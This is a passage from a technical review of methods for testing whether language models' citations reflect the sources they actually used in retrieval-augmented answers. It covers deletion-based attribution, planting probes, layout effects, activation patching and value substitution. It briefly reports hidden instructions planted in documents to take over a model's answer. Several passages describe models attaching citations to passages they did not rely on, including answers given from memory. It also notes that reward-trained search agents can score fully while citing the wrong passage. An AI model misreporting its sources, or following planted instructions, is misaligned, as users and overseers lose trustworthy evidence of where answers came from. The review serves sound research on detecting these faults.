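Liu and colleagues judge their shortcuts by how well they reproduce the large model's leave-one-out scores, so the shortcuts have the same problem with duplicates. If A and B are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs get a score near zero, and the method may discard them before it scores any sentences. The small model will also make A look more necessary than it was if the large model can produce the year without a source but the small one can't. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) is more theoretical. It studies how many runs are enough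 to approximate all the leave-one-out scores with a guarantee, assuming the model is stable in a certain sense.

A tester who can't get probabilities has to compare texts. Faizan and Alharthi's system deletes each passage, has the model write a new answer, and calculates

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

With ten passages this takes 11 runs per question, which was too many for their full evaluation of 7,405 questions, so they switched it off there. A passage counts as influential if its score reaches the median for that question, or a fixed minimum if that is higher. Because of this cut-off, about half the passages tend to count as influential, and the label reflects a passage's rank more than the size of its effect.

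Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If a tester deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead. The answer may then change because the remaining text states a different fact.

### Deleting passages at random

ContextCite deletes many sources at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered. Its sources are usually sentences. For a prompt with m of them, it works as follows:

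1. Flip a coin for each source to decide whether to keep it (v = 1) or delete it (v = 0).
2. Compute p, the probability of the original answer given only the sources that remain.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), called the logit. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but a logit has no limits, which suits a linear formula better.
4. Repeat this with new coin flips, 32 times in the cheapest version.
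5. Find the weights for which the following formula best fits the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ

Each source's weight is its attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This is why 32 runs can be enough for a 98-sentence prompt, as in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples. The number of runs needed grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter, which is usually small, and only slowly with the length of the prompt.

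Random deletion partly solves the problem of duplicates. Suppose "1932" has a probability of 0.98 if the model sees A, B or both, and 0.02 if it sees neither. The logits are 3.89 and −3.89. Both passages are missing in a quarter of the runs, and the drop in probability in those runs shows that the passages matter. If we ignore the penalty, the best fit gives A and B a weight of 3.89 each, whereas leave-one-out would give each a weight of 0.

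But the linear formula describes this model only roughly. It predicts probabilities of 12.5% with neither passage, 87.5% with one and 99.7% with both, because in a linear formula the second passage must add as much as the first.

The problem gets worse with more copies. If five passages give the year, all five are missing in an average of only one in 32 random deletions. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that the model never answers without the year in its context, in which case all five passages would score about zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information, and they recommend setting a few deletions aside to check whether the formula predicts their effects.

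The linear formula is an old idea, and its known weakness is the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption among those behind many explanation methods. Shapley values don't need it, but computing them exactly takes a run for every possible set of passages, which is 1,024 runs for ten passages and over a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, but describes exact computation as feasible only for small numbers of them. ContextCite's kind of fit can estimate Shapley values if some deletions are given more weight than others. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this, the unweighted fit was better at finding the sources whose removal most reduced the answer's probability.

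They evaluated ContextCite with two measures, which *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also describes as the field's existing metrics. The first is how far the answer's probability falls when the top-ranked sources are deleted, and the second is how well the scores predict the ranking of many random deletions by their effect on that probability. ContextCite generally did better than methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning, even with only 32 runs. As Jacovi and Goldberg would want, neither measure involves human opinion. But both work by deleting sources, so a good result is evidence that the scores capture dependence and does not establish whether the model used the sources.

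For some purposes, such as tracing an attack, dependence is what matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hidden instructions in documents to take over a model's answer, and in one set of tests ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. Deletion worked well because the instruction had no second copy and nothing in the model's memory could replace it.

ContextCite works poorly when one statement builds on another. Suppose a model takes a birth year from a passage and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To attribute the second sentence, ContextCite leaves the first in place and deletes parts of the prompt. The model can still calculate the age from the first sentence, so the passage gets a low score.

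*Tokengeist* (2026) handles such chains by tracing each statement to earlier text, then tracing that text further back. With ContextCite scoring each link, this raised the share of true sources found for one 7-billion-parameter model from 41.6% to 85.7%. Neither the immediate source nor the original one is a wrong answer in itself. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution score has no meaning until someone specifies the question. The model's earlier sentence is a good explanation of why it wrote "34" next, but a poor guide to which part of the prompt the age came from.

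### Necessity and sufficiency

A tester who already has a citation and wants to check it doesn't need to score every passage. Two comparisons are enough:

necessity = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except the cited ones)

sufficiency = log P(answer | only the cited passages) − log P(answer | all passages)

A citation does well if the answer becomes less likely without the cited passages (high necessity) and stays likely with only those passages (sufficiency close to zero or above). Jacovi and Goldberg call these two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

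Measuring both necessity and sufficiency is a good way to spot incomplete citations. If the model cites only A for "eight years", necessity is high, but sufficiency is very poor because the starting date is missing. The measures also work when A and B are duplicates and the model cites both, because the tester then removes them together and the answer's probability drops sharply. If the model cites only one of the duplicates, A, necessity is zero, even though the model may have got the year from A.

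The sufficiency score is unreliable when the model has memorized the answer. If it has memorized the year, "1932" stays likely with only passage A in the prompt, and is just as likely with only a passage about harbour ferries. The tester also needs a run with no passages to see whether the cited passage made the answer more likely.

*SelfCite* (2025) uses these comparisons to train a model. According to *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the training rewards citations based on how far the answer's probability drops when the cited text is removed and how little it drops when only that text is kept. The deletions happen during training, so the finished model can write citations without them. This may well make its citations track dependence better on average, but the citation for any particular answer is again only a prediction of what a deletion test would find.

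### Comparing distributions and looking inside the model

The methods so far follow the probability of one answer, but a passage can rearrange the model's whole distribution, meaning the probabilities of all the tokens it might write next. Li and colleagues' method, ARC-JSD, measures the rearrangement. It deletes one sentence at a time and compares the distribution before and after at each token of the original answer. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 (about 0.69) for distributions with nothing in common. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q) / 2, it is

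JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the average of log(P / M) over tokens drawn from P. ARC-JSD adds up the divergences over the answer's tokens, and the sentence with the highest total is the one it attributes the answer to.

The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a passage supports or opposes the answer. Suppose passage C, with its wrong year, lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.98 to 0.90 and makes "1930" more likely. C's leave-one-out score is −0.09, which correctly marks it as working against the answer, but its divergence is about +0.015. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign. It masks the context, measures how much the answer's log-probability changes, and traces that change backwards through the model's calculations to each token. The tokens' scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured change.

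MIRAGE, the method that Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced, also looks inside the model. For "It opened in 1932", it would work like this:

1. Compare the model's distribution at each answer token with and without all the passages, using KL. Words like "opened" will probably change little, while "1932" may change a lot. MIRAGE keeps the tokens that change most.
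2. For each of these, find what the model would have written without the passages, perhaps "1930".
3. Compute a gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change in each passage token would affect the gap between the probabilities of "1932" and "1930".
4. Keep the passage tokens with the largest gradients, for example the top three or the top 5%, and cite the documents that contain them.

If the model would predict the year with near certainty without the passages, they hardly change its distribution, and MIRAGE should leave "1932" uncited. But one version of MIRAGE sets its cut-off at one standard deviation above the average change for the same answer, which will usually select some tokens even when every change is small.

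The gradient step comes closer than deletion to measuring whether the model used a passage, because it is computed with all the passages in place. In principle, it could give A and B different scores when both contain the year. But a gradient still measures how sensitive the model is to a slight change in a passage, and it would take separate evidence to show that the information came from that passage.

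The published tests of MIRAGE and ARC-JSD only partly provide such evidence. Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with people's judgements of whether each document supports the answer. Li and colleagues mainly measured how often ARC-JSD's top sentence matched the one marked as correct in a question-answering dataset, and by this measure it was on average about 10.7% more accurate than the alternatives. Both tests use the kind of answer key that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. If a model ignores a relevant passage and answers from memory, a method scores lower for correctly giving that passage no credit. Li and colleagues also report that deleting the top sentence causes the largest drop in the answer's probability, which is better evidence, though again only of dependence.

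### Access and cost

The methods differ in how much of the model a tester must see and how many times the model must run. In the table, m is the number of passages or sentences to score.

| Method | Access needed | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on text | Control of the passages, and the written answers | m + 1 |
| Leave-one-out on probabilities | Probability of a given answer | m + 1, less work with AttriBoT |
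| Exact Shapley values | Probability of a given answer | 2 to the power m |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given answer | 32 to 256 in its main tests |
| Necessity and sufficiency of one citation | Probability of a given answer | 3, or 4 with a run without passages |
| ARC-JSD | Full distribution at each token | m + 1 |
| MIRAGE | The model's parameters | About 2, plus a gradient calculation for each selected token |

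Which method takes the least compute depends on the length of the prompt. One of Li and colleagues' datasets averages about 94 sentences per question, so ARC-JSD needs about 95 runs, while ContextCite can work with 32. For a prompt of five sentences, ARC-JSD needs only six. ContextCite can also reuse the same set of runs for every statement in an answer, and the runs can be done in parallel.

Access is usually the tighter limit for commercial products. Abbas and colleagues note that their tests need token probabilities with and without the retrieved passages, and that closed frontier models don't expose these probabilities. A developer who supplies the passages can still delete them one by one and compare the written answers. Someone using a finished search product often can't, because the product selects the passages and may retrieve different ones the next time.

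## Citations that follow a source's wording or layout

A tester who can edit the passages but can't see the model's probabilities can still check whether an edit changes the citation. Suppose the bridge assistant writes "It opened in 1932" and cites passage A. The tester leaves A alone, pastes "opened in 1932" at the end of a passage about harbour ferries, and asks the same question again. If the answer stays the same but now cites the ferry passage, the pasted words probably caused the change, since nothing else in that passage concerns the bridge's opening.

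### Planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues ran this test, the planting probe, on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took 1,444 real user questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. Cohere's prompt has the model list the relevant passages and the ones it will cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer again with citations.

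Wallat and colleagues then copied a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, onto the end of another passage and repeated the question. When first asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. After they added that name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model also cited the Nixon passage.

They planted phrases in random passages from other questions, in retrieved passages that the model had rated relevant but not cited, and in passages that it had cited for something else. The model sometimes worded its new answer differently, which left no citation to compare, so they counted only the cases in which the phrase reappeared. The last column of the table also includes the dropped cases.

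| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared | Model cited the planted passage | Share of reappearances | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The highest figure, 57%, is a share of the planted cases in which the phrase reappeared. The paper's abstract describes it more broadly, stating that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The figure doesn't apply to all the citations that Command R+ writes, because in ordinary use nobody has pasted the model's own words into a competing passage.

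In the *Rocky* example, the model also kept its original citations and added one more. Command R+ cites about three passages per phrase on average, so it can add a citation without dropping another, and a reader who opened passage 1 would still find the support.

Some planted passages may really have contained the claim. To check, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited the planted passage and gave the model only that passage. When the planted passage was a relevant but previously uncited one, the model produced the phrase again in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 of 273 when it received only the passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most planted passages did not contain the claim. That seems right, but the check is noisy. They had expected the model to produce the phrase almost never from planted passages and much more often from the cited ones.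 In some of the 57 cases, the model may have answered from parametric memory.

Wallat and colleagues suspect that the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage with matching tokens. The probe tests only the matching. Command R+ could have read "Carl Weathers" in passage 1, written it, and then placed its markers on every passage that contained the name. The citation to passage 1 would then be faithful, even though a crude rule produced it. A positive result does show that matching words can be enough for the model to cite a passage, so a citation identifies the real source only when that source happens to be the passage with the matching words.

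### A control with nothing planted

Editing a prompt can change the citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control to measure this effect. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, roughly 500 questions from each of four datasets. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could gain a citation only by displacing another passage.

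In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the input.

They subtract the control from the raw result:

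attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)

They worked out two of the three control values before running anything:

- For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim, the control is 0. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. If the model always picks the most likely token, as it did here, it also repeats its original answer, which did not cite this passage for the claim.
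- For a passage that the model had cited for a different sentence, the control is 100% if the tester counts a citation anywhere in the answer. The tester chose the passage because the answer already cited it.
- For a random passage from another question, the tester has to measure the control, because the passage itself is new to the prompt. The models cited such a passage without any planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

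A raw citation rate can be misleading without a control. Passages that the base model had already cited elsewhere kept a citation in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% without them, so the attributable rate is negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the control fell to about 0 and the attributable rate was 11% to 20%, although only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for the citation attached to the copied phrase, so this problem probably doesn't explain their 55%.

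Khan and Bhuyan's main test uses retrieved but uncited passages. The base model moved its citation to the planted passage for 52 of 371 claims on NaturalQuestions (14.0%), 29 of 319 on QAMPARI (9.1%), 64 of 433 on HAGRID (14.8%) and 25 of 864 on RAGTruth (2.9%). The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses web text and has longer answers. The data don't show which difference explains its lower rate.

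They include every claim, whether or not the planted words reappear, because the same words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted. A fair comparison with Command R+ therefore uses the last column of the table above. On NaturalQuestions, the two models are close for random passages (9% for Command R+ and 11% for Qwen) but far apart for relevant, uncited ones (39% and 14%). One likely reason is the citation format, since Command R+ can add a relevant-looking passage to its list, while Qwen has to drop a citation to make room. This is only a guess, because the models and the choice of planted words also differ.

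Khan and Bhuyan summarise their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. The three datasets together give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. Calling these citations "unfaithful" is a bigger problem, because the rate counts citations that moved after an edit. Without the edit, a user asking about the Joker would have seen a link to the article on Heath Ledger, and the model may well have used that article.

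### Obedience as a rival explanation

Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection themselves. They prompt the model to answer using only the numbered passages. After the edit, the cartoon summary contains the words of the claim, so citing it could count as following the instruction. They suggest checking a sample of the moved citations by hand to see how often this applies, but have not done so.

The objection is strongest where the planted words and the rest of the passage together come close to stating the claim. The cartoon summary mentions Batman and the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a lenient reader could finish the sentence. A reader couldn't do this with a passage about Nixon that ends with "Carl Weathers". Both models cited random passages less often than relevant ones, as obedience predicts, but a model that matched words and topic together would do the same.

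The model cited a fragment even though its context contained a full statement of the fact. If it did this because it was following instructions, the choice would be less foolish, but these citations would be no better as evidence of where the answer came from.

The control also has a gap, because it removes the planted words without replacing them, and those words always go at the end of the passage. Models might favour text in that position or react to any stray fragment. Appending four unrelated words to the same passage would test this.

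### Search agents trained by reinforcement learning

The same study tests whether training a model to search also improves its citations. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents, models that write their own queries, read the results and may search again before answering. All three started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so different starting models don't confound the comparison. Their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely.

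The reward comes mainly from automatically comparing the final answer with a reference answer. R-Search also rewards evidence quality, which, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), it measures by how well an answer generated from the question and the collected evidence matches the reference. So an agent can earn a full reward while citing the wrong passage.

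The table shows how often the base model's citation followed the planted words, and how many percentage points higher or lower each agent's rate was.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 14.0% | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

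Only one of the twelve differences, for R-Search on RAGTruth, is statistically significant, and it is in the wrong direction. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. They would probably have noticed if training had halved the rate on NaturalQuestions, but could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 11%.

The agents' rates also cover different sets of questions, because each rate includes only the questions that the agent answered in the required format. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. The study didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

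Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that differences in search would not be mixed with differences in citing. The main limit of this design is that the search agents could not run their own searches. An agent that normally runs several searches may cite differently when it has chosen the evidence itself.

Results from agents that do run their own searches suggest that this could matter. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Search-R1 method and counted how many of its correct answers had the reference answer in the search results. On the Bamboogle question set, this share fell from 84.0% before training to 42.9% afterwards, even though accuracy rose. For more than half of its correct answers, the trained agent had found no passage containing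 the answer, so it would have had nothing suitable to cite.

Averaged over seven question sets, the share rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, so the fall on Bamboogle is not typical. The 84.0% is also based on few correct answers, since the untrained model got only 12% of the Bamboogle questions exactly right. Liu and colleagues did not measure citations.

To fix this, they change how training assigns credit. A correct answer receives slightly less credit if the agent skipped evidence it could have found, and a useful search keeps more of its credit when the final answer is wrong. No adjustment exceeds 10%, yet the average share of correct answers with retrieved evidence rose to 93.4%. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) includes citations in the reward more directly, by giving runs that reach the correct answer an extra score that takes citations into account.

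Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting probe during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This is practical because the probe takes little compute and needs no judge. However, the model may learn to ignore fragments at the end of a passage but still match words everywhere else. Its developers would then need a different test to find out whether citing had improved.

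### The same facts in a different layout

Matching words is one shallow reason for citing a passage, and layout could be another. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested this on transcripts of real searches by an agent running on GPT-5.4:

1. The agent answered 129 everyday questions using its own web searches, and they saved every query and result.
2. They looked for pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact, so that the agent could properly cite either one. They used 113 pairs, and a human reviewer who couldn't see the outcomes later confirmed 103 of them.
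3. They chose one page of each pair as the target. A different model, Grok 4.3, rewrote it once as plain prose and once with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same and the lengths similar.
4. They put one version back into the saved transcript, with the target either above or below the other page, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again. Nothing else in the transcript changed.

In one pair, both pages are from the US State Department's travel site and explain that some countries require a passport to be valid for six months beyond the trip. GPT-5.4 never cited the target page when it was written in prose. When the page had headings and lists, GPT-5.4 cited it three times in one answer and four times in the other. It cited the competing page in all four answers.

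Across all the pairs, the structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), on top of an average of about 2.7. The total number of citations in the answer did not rise. The chance that the model cited the target at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but this result is less clear because the interval runs from −1.4 to +10.4.

The two versions were separate rewrites, so they differed in wording as well as layout. Selvam and Ghosh therefore added a stricter test, in which software put each sentence of the prose version on its own list row without changing the wording. The model was 6.7 percentage points more likely to cite the target in this layout (interval 1.1 to 12.4). Taken alone, this would be good evidence that layout affects citation even when the wording is identical.

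The list-layout result did not hold up when Selvam and Ghosh regenerated the answers for the pairs belonging to 30 of the 89 underlying facts. For these pairs, the list layout lowered the chance of a citation by 1.7 points in the original answers and by 8.3 points in the new ones. They had also added the layout test after the main experiment, and they draw no general conclusion about lists from it. The gain of half a citation, by contrast, was almost the same in the repeat, at 0.55. So structured rewrites probably attract more citations from GPT-5.4, but it is unclear how much of the effect comes from layout alone.

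Other experiments have found at most a small effect of layout. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials in which they gave one of six models two invented product reviews and recorded which one it cited first. They report odds ratios, where 1 means that a difference between the reviews had no effect. The ratio for organised sections instead of dense paragraphs was between 0.78 and 1.68, depending on the model, while the ratio for including the question's key terms was between 6 and 40. The ratio for a 2026 date instead of a 2019 date was at least 14 in every model, although the product facts were the same.

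For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from live engines over 90 days. Among pages from the same website, headings, lists and tables had no detectable effect on citations, but pages whose title or best paragraph resembled the questions were cited more. ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had retrieved, and retrieval explained far more of the variation in citations than the pages' content did. Similar wording therefore seems to help mainly by getting a page into the model's input, before the model writes its answer, so this result is not clear evidence of the planting effect in real products.

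The order of the passages can also affect citations, by varying amounts. In Selvam and Ghosh's original transcripts, GPT-5.4 cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a result list and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Search engines put better pages first, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of position. Placing the target above its competitor raised the target's chance of being cited by 7.9 points in the main experiment, but changed it by 0.0 points in a separate set of 56 pairs. Chen and Koudas showed eight real sources in rotating order to a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano. It cited the same source 60% of the time when that source came first and 43% of the time when it came last. A small Gemini model showed no such pattern.

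The citations may still have been faithful. If two pages state the same fact, a model may read it from the one that is easier to parse or comes first, and then cite that page correctly. Selvam and Ghosh note that they measured visible credit, not what the model relied on. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence about a page's quality, since an equally good source may have gone uncited because of a date, a heading or its position in a list.

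Citations can also change by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh gave GPT-5.4 the same input twice, it cited the target in one run but not the other in 15% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan could treat their main control as 0 only because their model always picked the most likely token. Anyone running the planting probe on a commercial system that doesn't do this would have to repeat the unedited question many times to measure how often the citation changes by chance.

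### How activation patching works

In the experiments so far, researchers change a model's input and observe its output. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can also change its internal calculations. In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, each token passes through 32 layers. Every layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token position separately. The numbers that the attention heads and MLPs produce are called activations.

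Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's output with the saved version. If the model now leans towards "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark.

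What patching tests depends on its direction. Suppose one prompt leads to a citation and another doesn't. Copying a component's activation from the citing run into the non-citing run (denoising) tests whether that component is enough to restore the citation. Copying in the opposite direction (noising) tests whether the model still produces the citation without the component's original activation.

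Restoring and corrupting components of the model can give sharply different results. If a citation requires two components to agree, restoring only one has no effect, while corrupting either one removes the citation. If either component is enough, corrupting one has no effect because the other still produces the citation. Duplicate passages cause the same problem for leave-one-out scores.

### How one model decides to cite

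In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to study the citations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt contains one document, one question and the start of an answer. In their example, the document is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the answer begins "The capital of Uganda is". They instruct the model to cite the document if it is relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. In a second prompt, they replace the document with an irrelevant sentence of the same form, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru".

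After "Kampala", the model either opens a square bracket to begin a citation or writes a full stop. The measure is therefore

d = log P(opening bracket) − log P(full stop)

and the score of a patch, when restoring a citation, is

(d after patching − d with the irrelevant document) / (d with the relevant document − d with the irrelevant document)

For example, if the value is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. This means the patch restored half of the model's preference for citing.

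The patching results suggest a three-stage process. In the first stage, the model detects that the document and the question mention the same entity. An MLP in the first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and information from there reaches "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same words in both prompts, so the activations at its "Uganda" can differ only because of the preceding document. Patching those activations was enough to restore or break the citation.

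Many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. This is expected when several conditions must all hold. At the end of the answer, later components make an opening bracket more likely than a full stop.

Van Dort and Heuss expected that, if the citation was faithful, the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", would be central to the decision to cite. It was not among the most decisive influences. They infer that a shallow check, running alongside the process of answering, may determine whether the model cites. Such a check would place the marker correctly most of the time, because a document that mentions Uganda is usually the relevant one. It would also place the marker when the model had produced "Kampala"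 from memory without using the document.

The two documents differ in more than the name, which weakens the evidence that the model only checks whether the names match. One document gives the capital of Uganda, and the other doesn't mention Uganda. The activations at "Uganda" in the question could carry a signal that the names match, but they could also carry the fact that the capital is Kampala, taken from the document. A third document, such as "Uganda is a country in East Africa", would help to separate these possibilities. If the model cited it for "Kampala", a matching name would be enough to produce the citation.

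Strengthening the components that favour citing, by multiplying their outputs by 1.2, restored more than 90% of missing citations. Weakening the necessary components, by multiplying their outputs by 0.6, removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. With only 13 cases, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

They then tried the same components, without adjustment, on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require several documents. The number of answers that were correct and cited exactly the right documents rose from 4 to 124, still less than 2% of the questions. Some failures were only in format, such as "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number.

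These interventions are good evidence that the components help control whether a citation appears, but the components seem to raise or lower citation in general. Across the full set of single-document questions, strengthening them produced more correct citations and also slightly more citations to irrelevant documents. Nothing in the results suggests that they distinguish a document the model used from one it merely matched.

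Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested. Here the main analysis covers one 8-billion-parameter model, one sentence template and one document per prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that different measures and ways of corrupting the input could lead to different conclusions. A measure that compares the bracket with the full stop can't distinguish a component that promotes citations from one that only makes the model less likely to end the sentence.

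Results from one model and one template can still show that a model that follows citation instructions well can decide whether to cite using signals about how well the document matches the question, with the answer itself playing a smaller part than expected. They can't show how often this happens in other models, or whether models trained specifically to cite, such as Command R+, work the same way. The main analysis also doesn't show how a model chooses among five passages, since this one only had to decide whether to cite a single document. To find out whether such citations are faithful, researchers would also need to trace the components that produce the answer and see how much they overlap with those that produce the citation, which van Dort and Heuss leave to future work.

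## Answers from memory that carry citations

Whether a citation is faithful depends on where the answer came from. A tester can get some evidence about that without looking inside the model by changing a fact in all the retrieved passages, asking the same question again and checking whether the answer changes to match. Abbas and colleagues used this method, called value substitution, to estimate how often open models answer from parametric memory and still cite a passage.

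### Changing a fact in every passage

In the bridge example, passages A and B give 1932 as the opening year, and C wrongly gives 1930. The test would go like this:

1. Ask the question with the original passages. The model answers "1932" and cites A.
2. Replace "1932" with a false year, such as 1936, wherever it appears in the passages and their titles.
3. Ask the question again and change nothing else.
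4. If the model now answers "1936", label the claim as coming from the passages. If it still answers "1932", label it as coming from memory. If the answer contains neither year or both, discard the case.

The model might also switch to 1930, which C still gives, and the tester would then discard the case. Questions that contain the value don't qualify, because the model could read it there.

If a tester deletes only one passage, the model can still get the year from the other. Value substitution avoids this problem by changing the year in both A and B. The passages then give a different year from the model's memory, so the answer can't match both. However, the test doesn't show which passage the model used. A model that answers "1936" and cites A could have read the year in B.

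### How often the models answered from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. They gave each model 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question. The test only works on answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appears in the passages, and about 70% of the answers had one. After discards, each model had between 417 and 498 claims left.

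| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 0.6% to 2.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 4.5% to 9.3% | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 6.1% to 11.2% | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 6.0% to 11.2% | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 10.4% to 16.9% | 50 of 56 (89%) |
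| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 12.6% to 19.4% | 66 of 70 (94%) |

The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, though the differences between the three largest are not clear-cut. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B has nearly twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B with almost the same number of parameters.

The rates also depend on how far the tester moves the date. The table uses changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With changes of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. For the bridge, a change of 150 years would put the opening in 1782, six years before the British founded Sydney. A model could reject that date without remembering anything about the bridge. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures "resistance to contradicting evidence", and they treat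 the results from the smallest changes as the closest to a measure of where answers come from.

The prompt also affected the rate, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 5.4% with no worked examples of a cited answer and 12.6% with four. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no detectable difference. Abbas and colleagues also tried two other question sets, but these produced only four and three memory claims, too few to conclude much.

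In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the memory claims had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages (93% to 98%). The presence of a citation is therefore almost useless for telling whether one of these models used its passages. All of the citations on memory claims were also visibly wrong, because the edit had removed the original value from every passage. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 and cited two passages, though the passages now gave 1866. The planting probe showed that matching words can be enough for a model to cite a passage. These cases suggest that the right subject can also be enough, even without the matching number.

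### Checking the labels

Abbas and colleagues found and reported a serious flaw in the first version of their test. They had edited the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text. If the model took the true year, 2016, from the title, the test wrongly labelled the answer as coming from memory.

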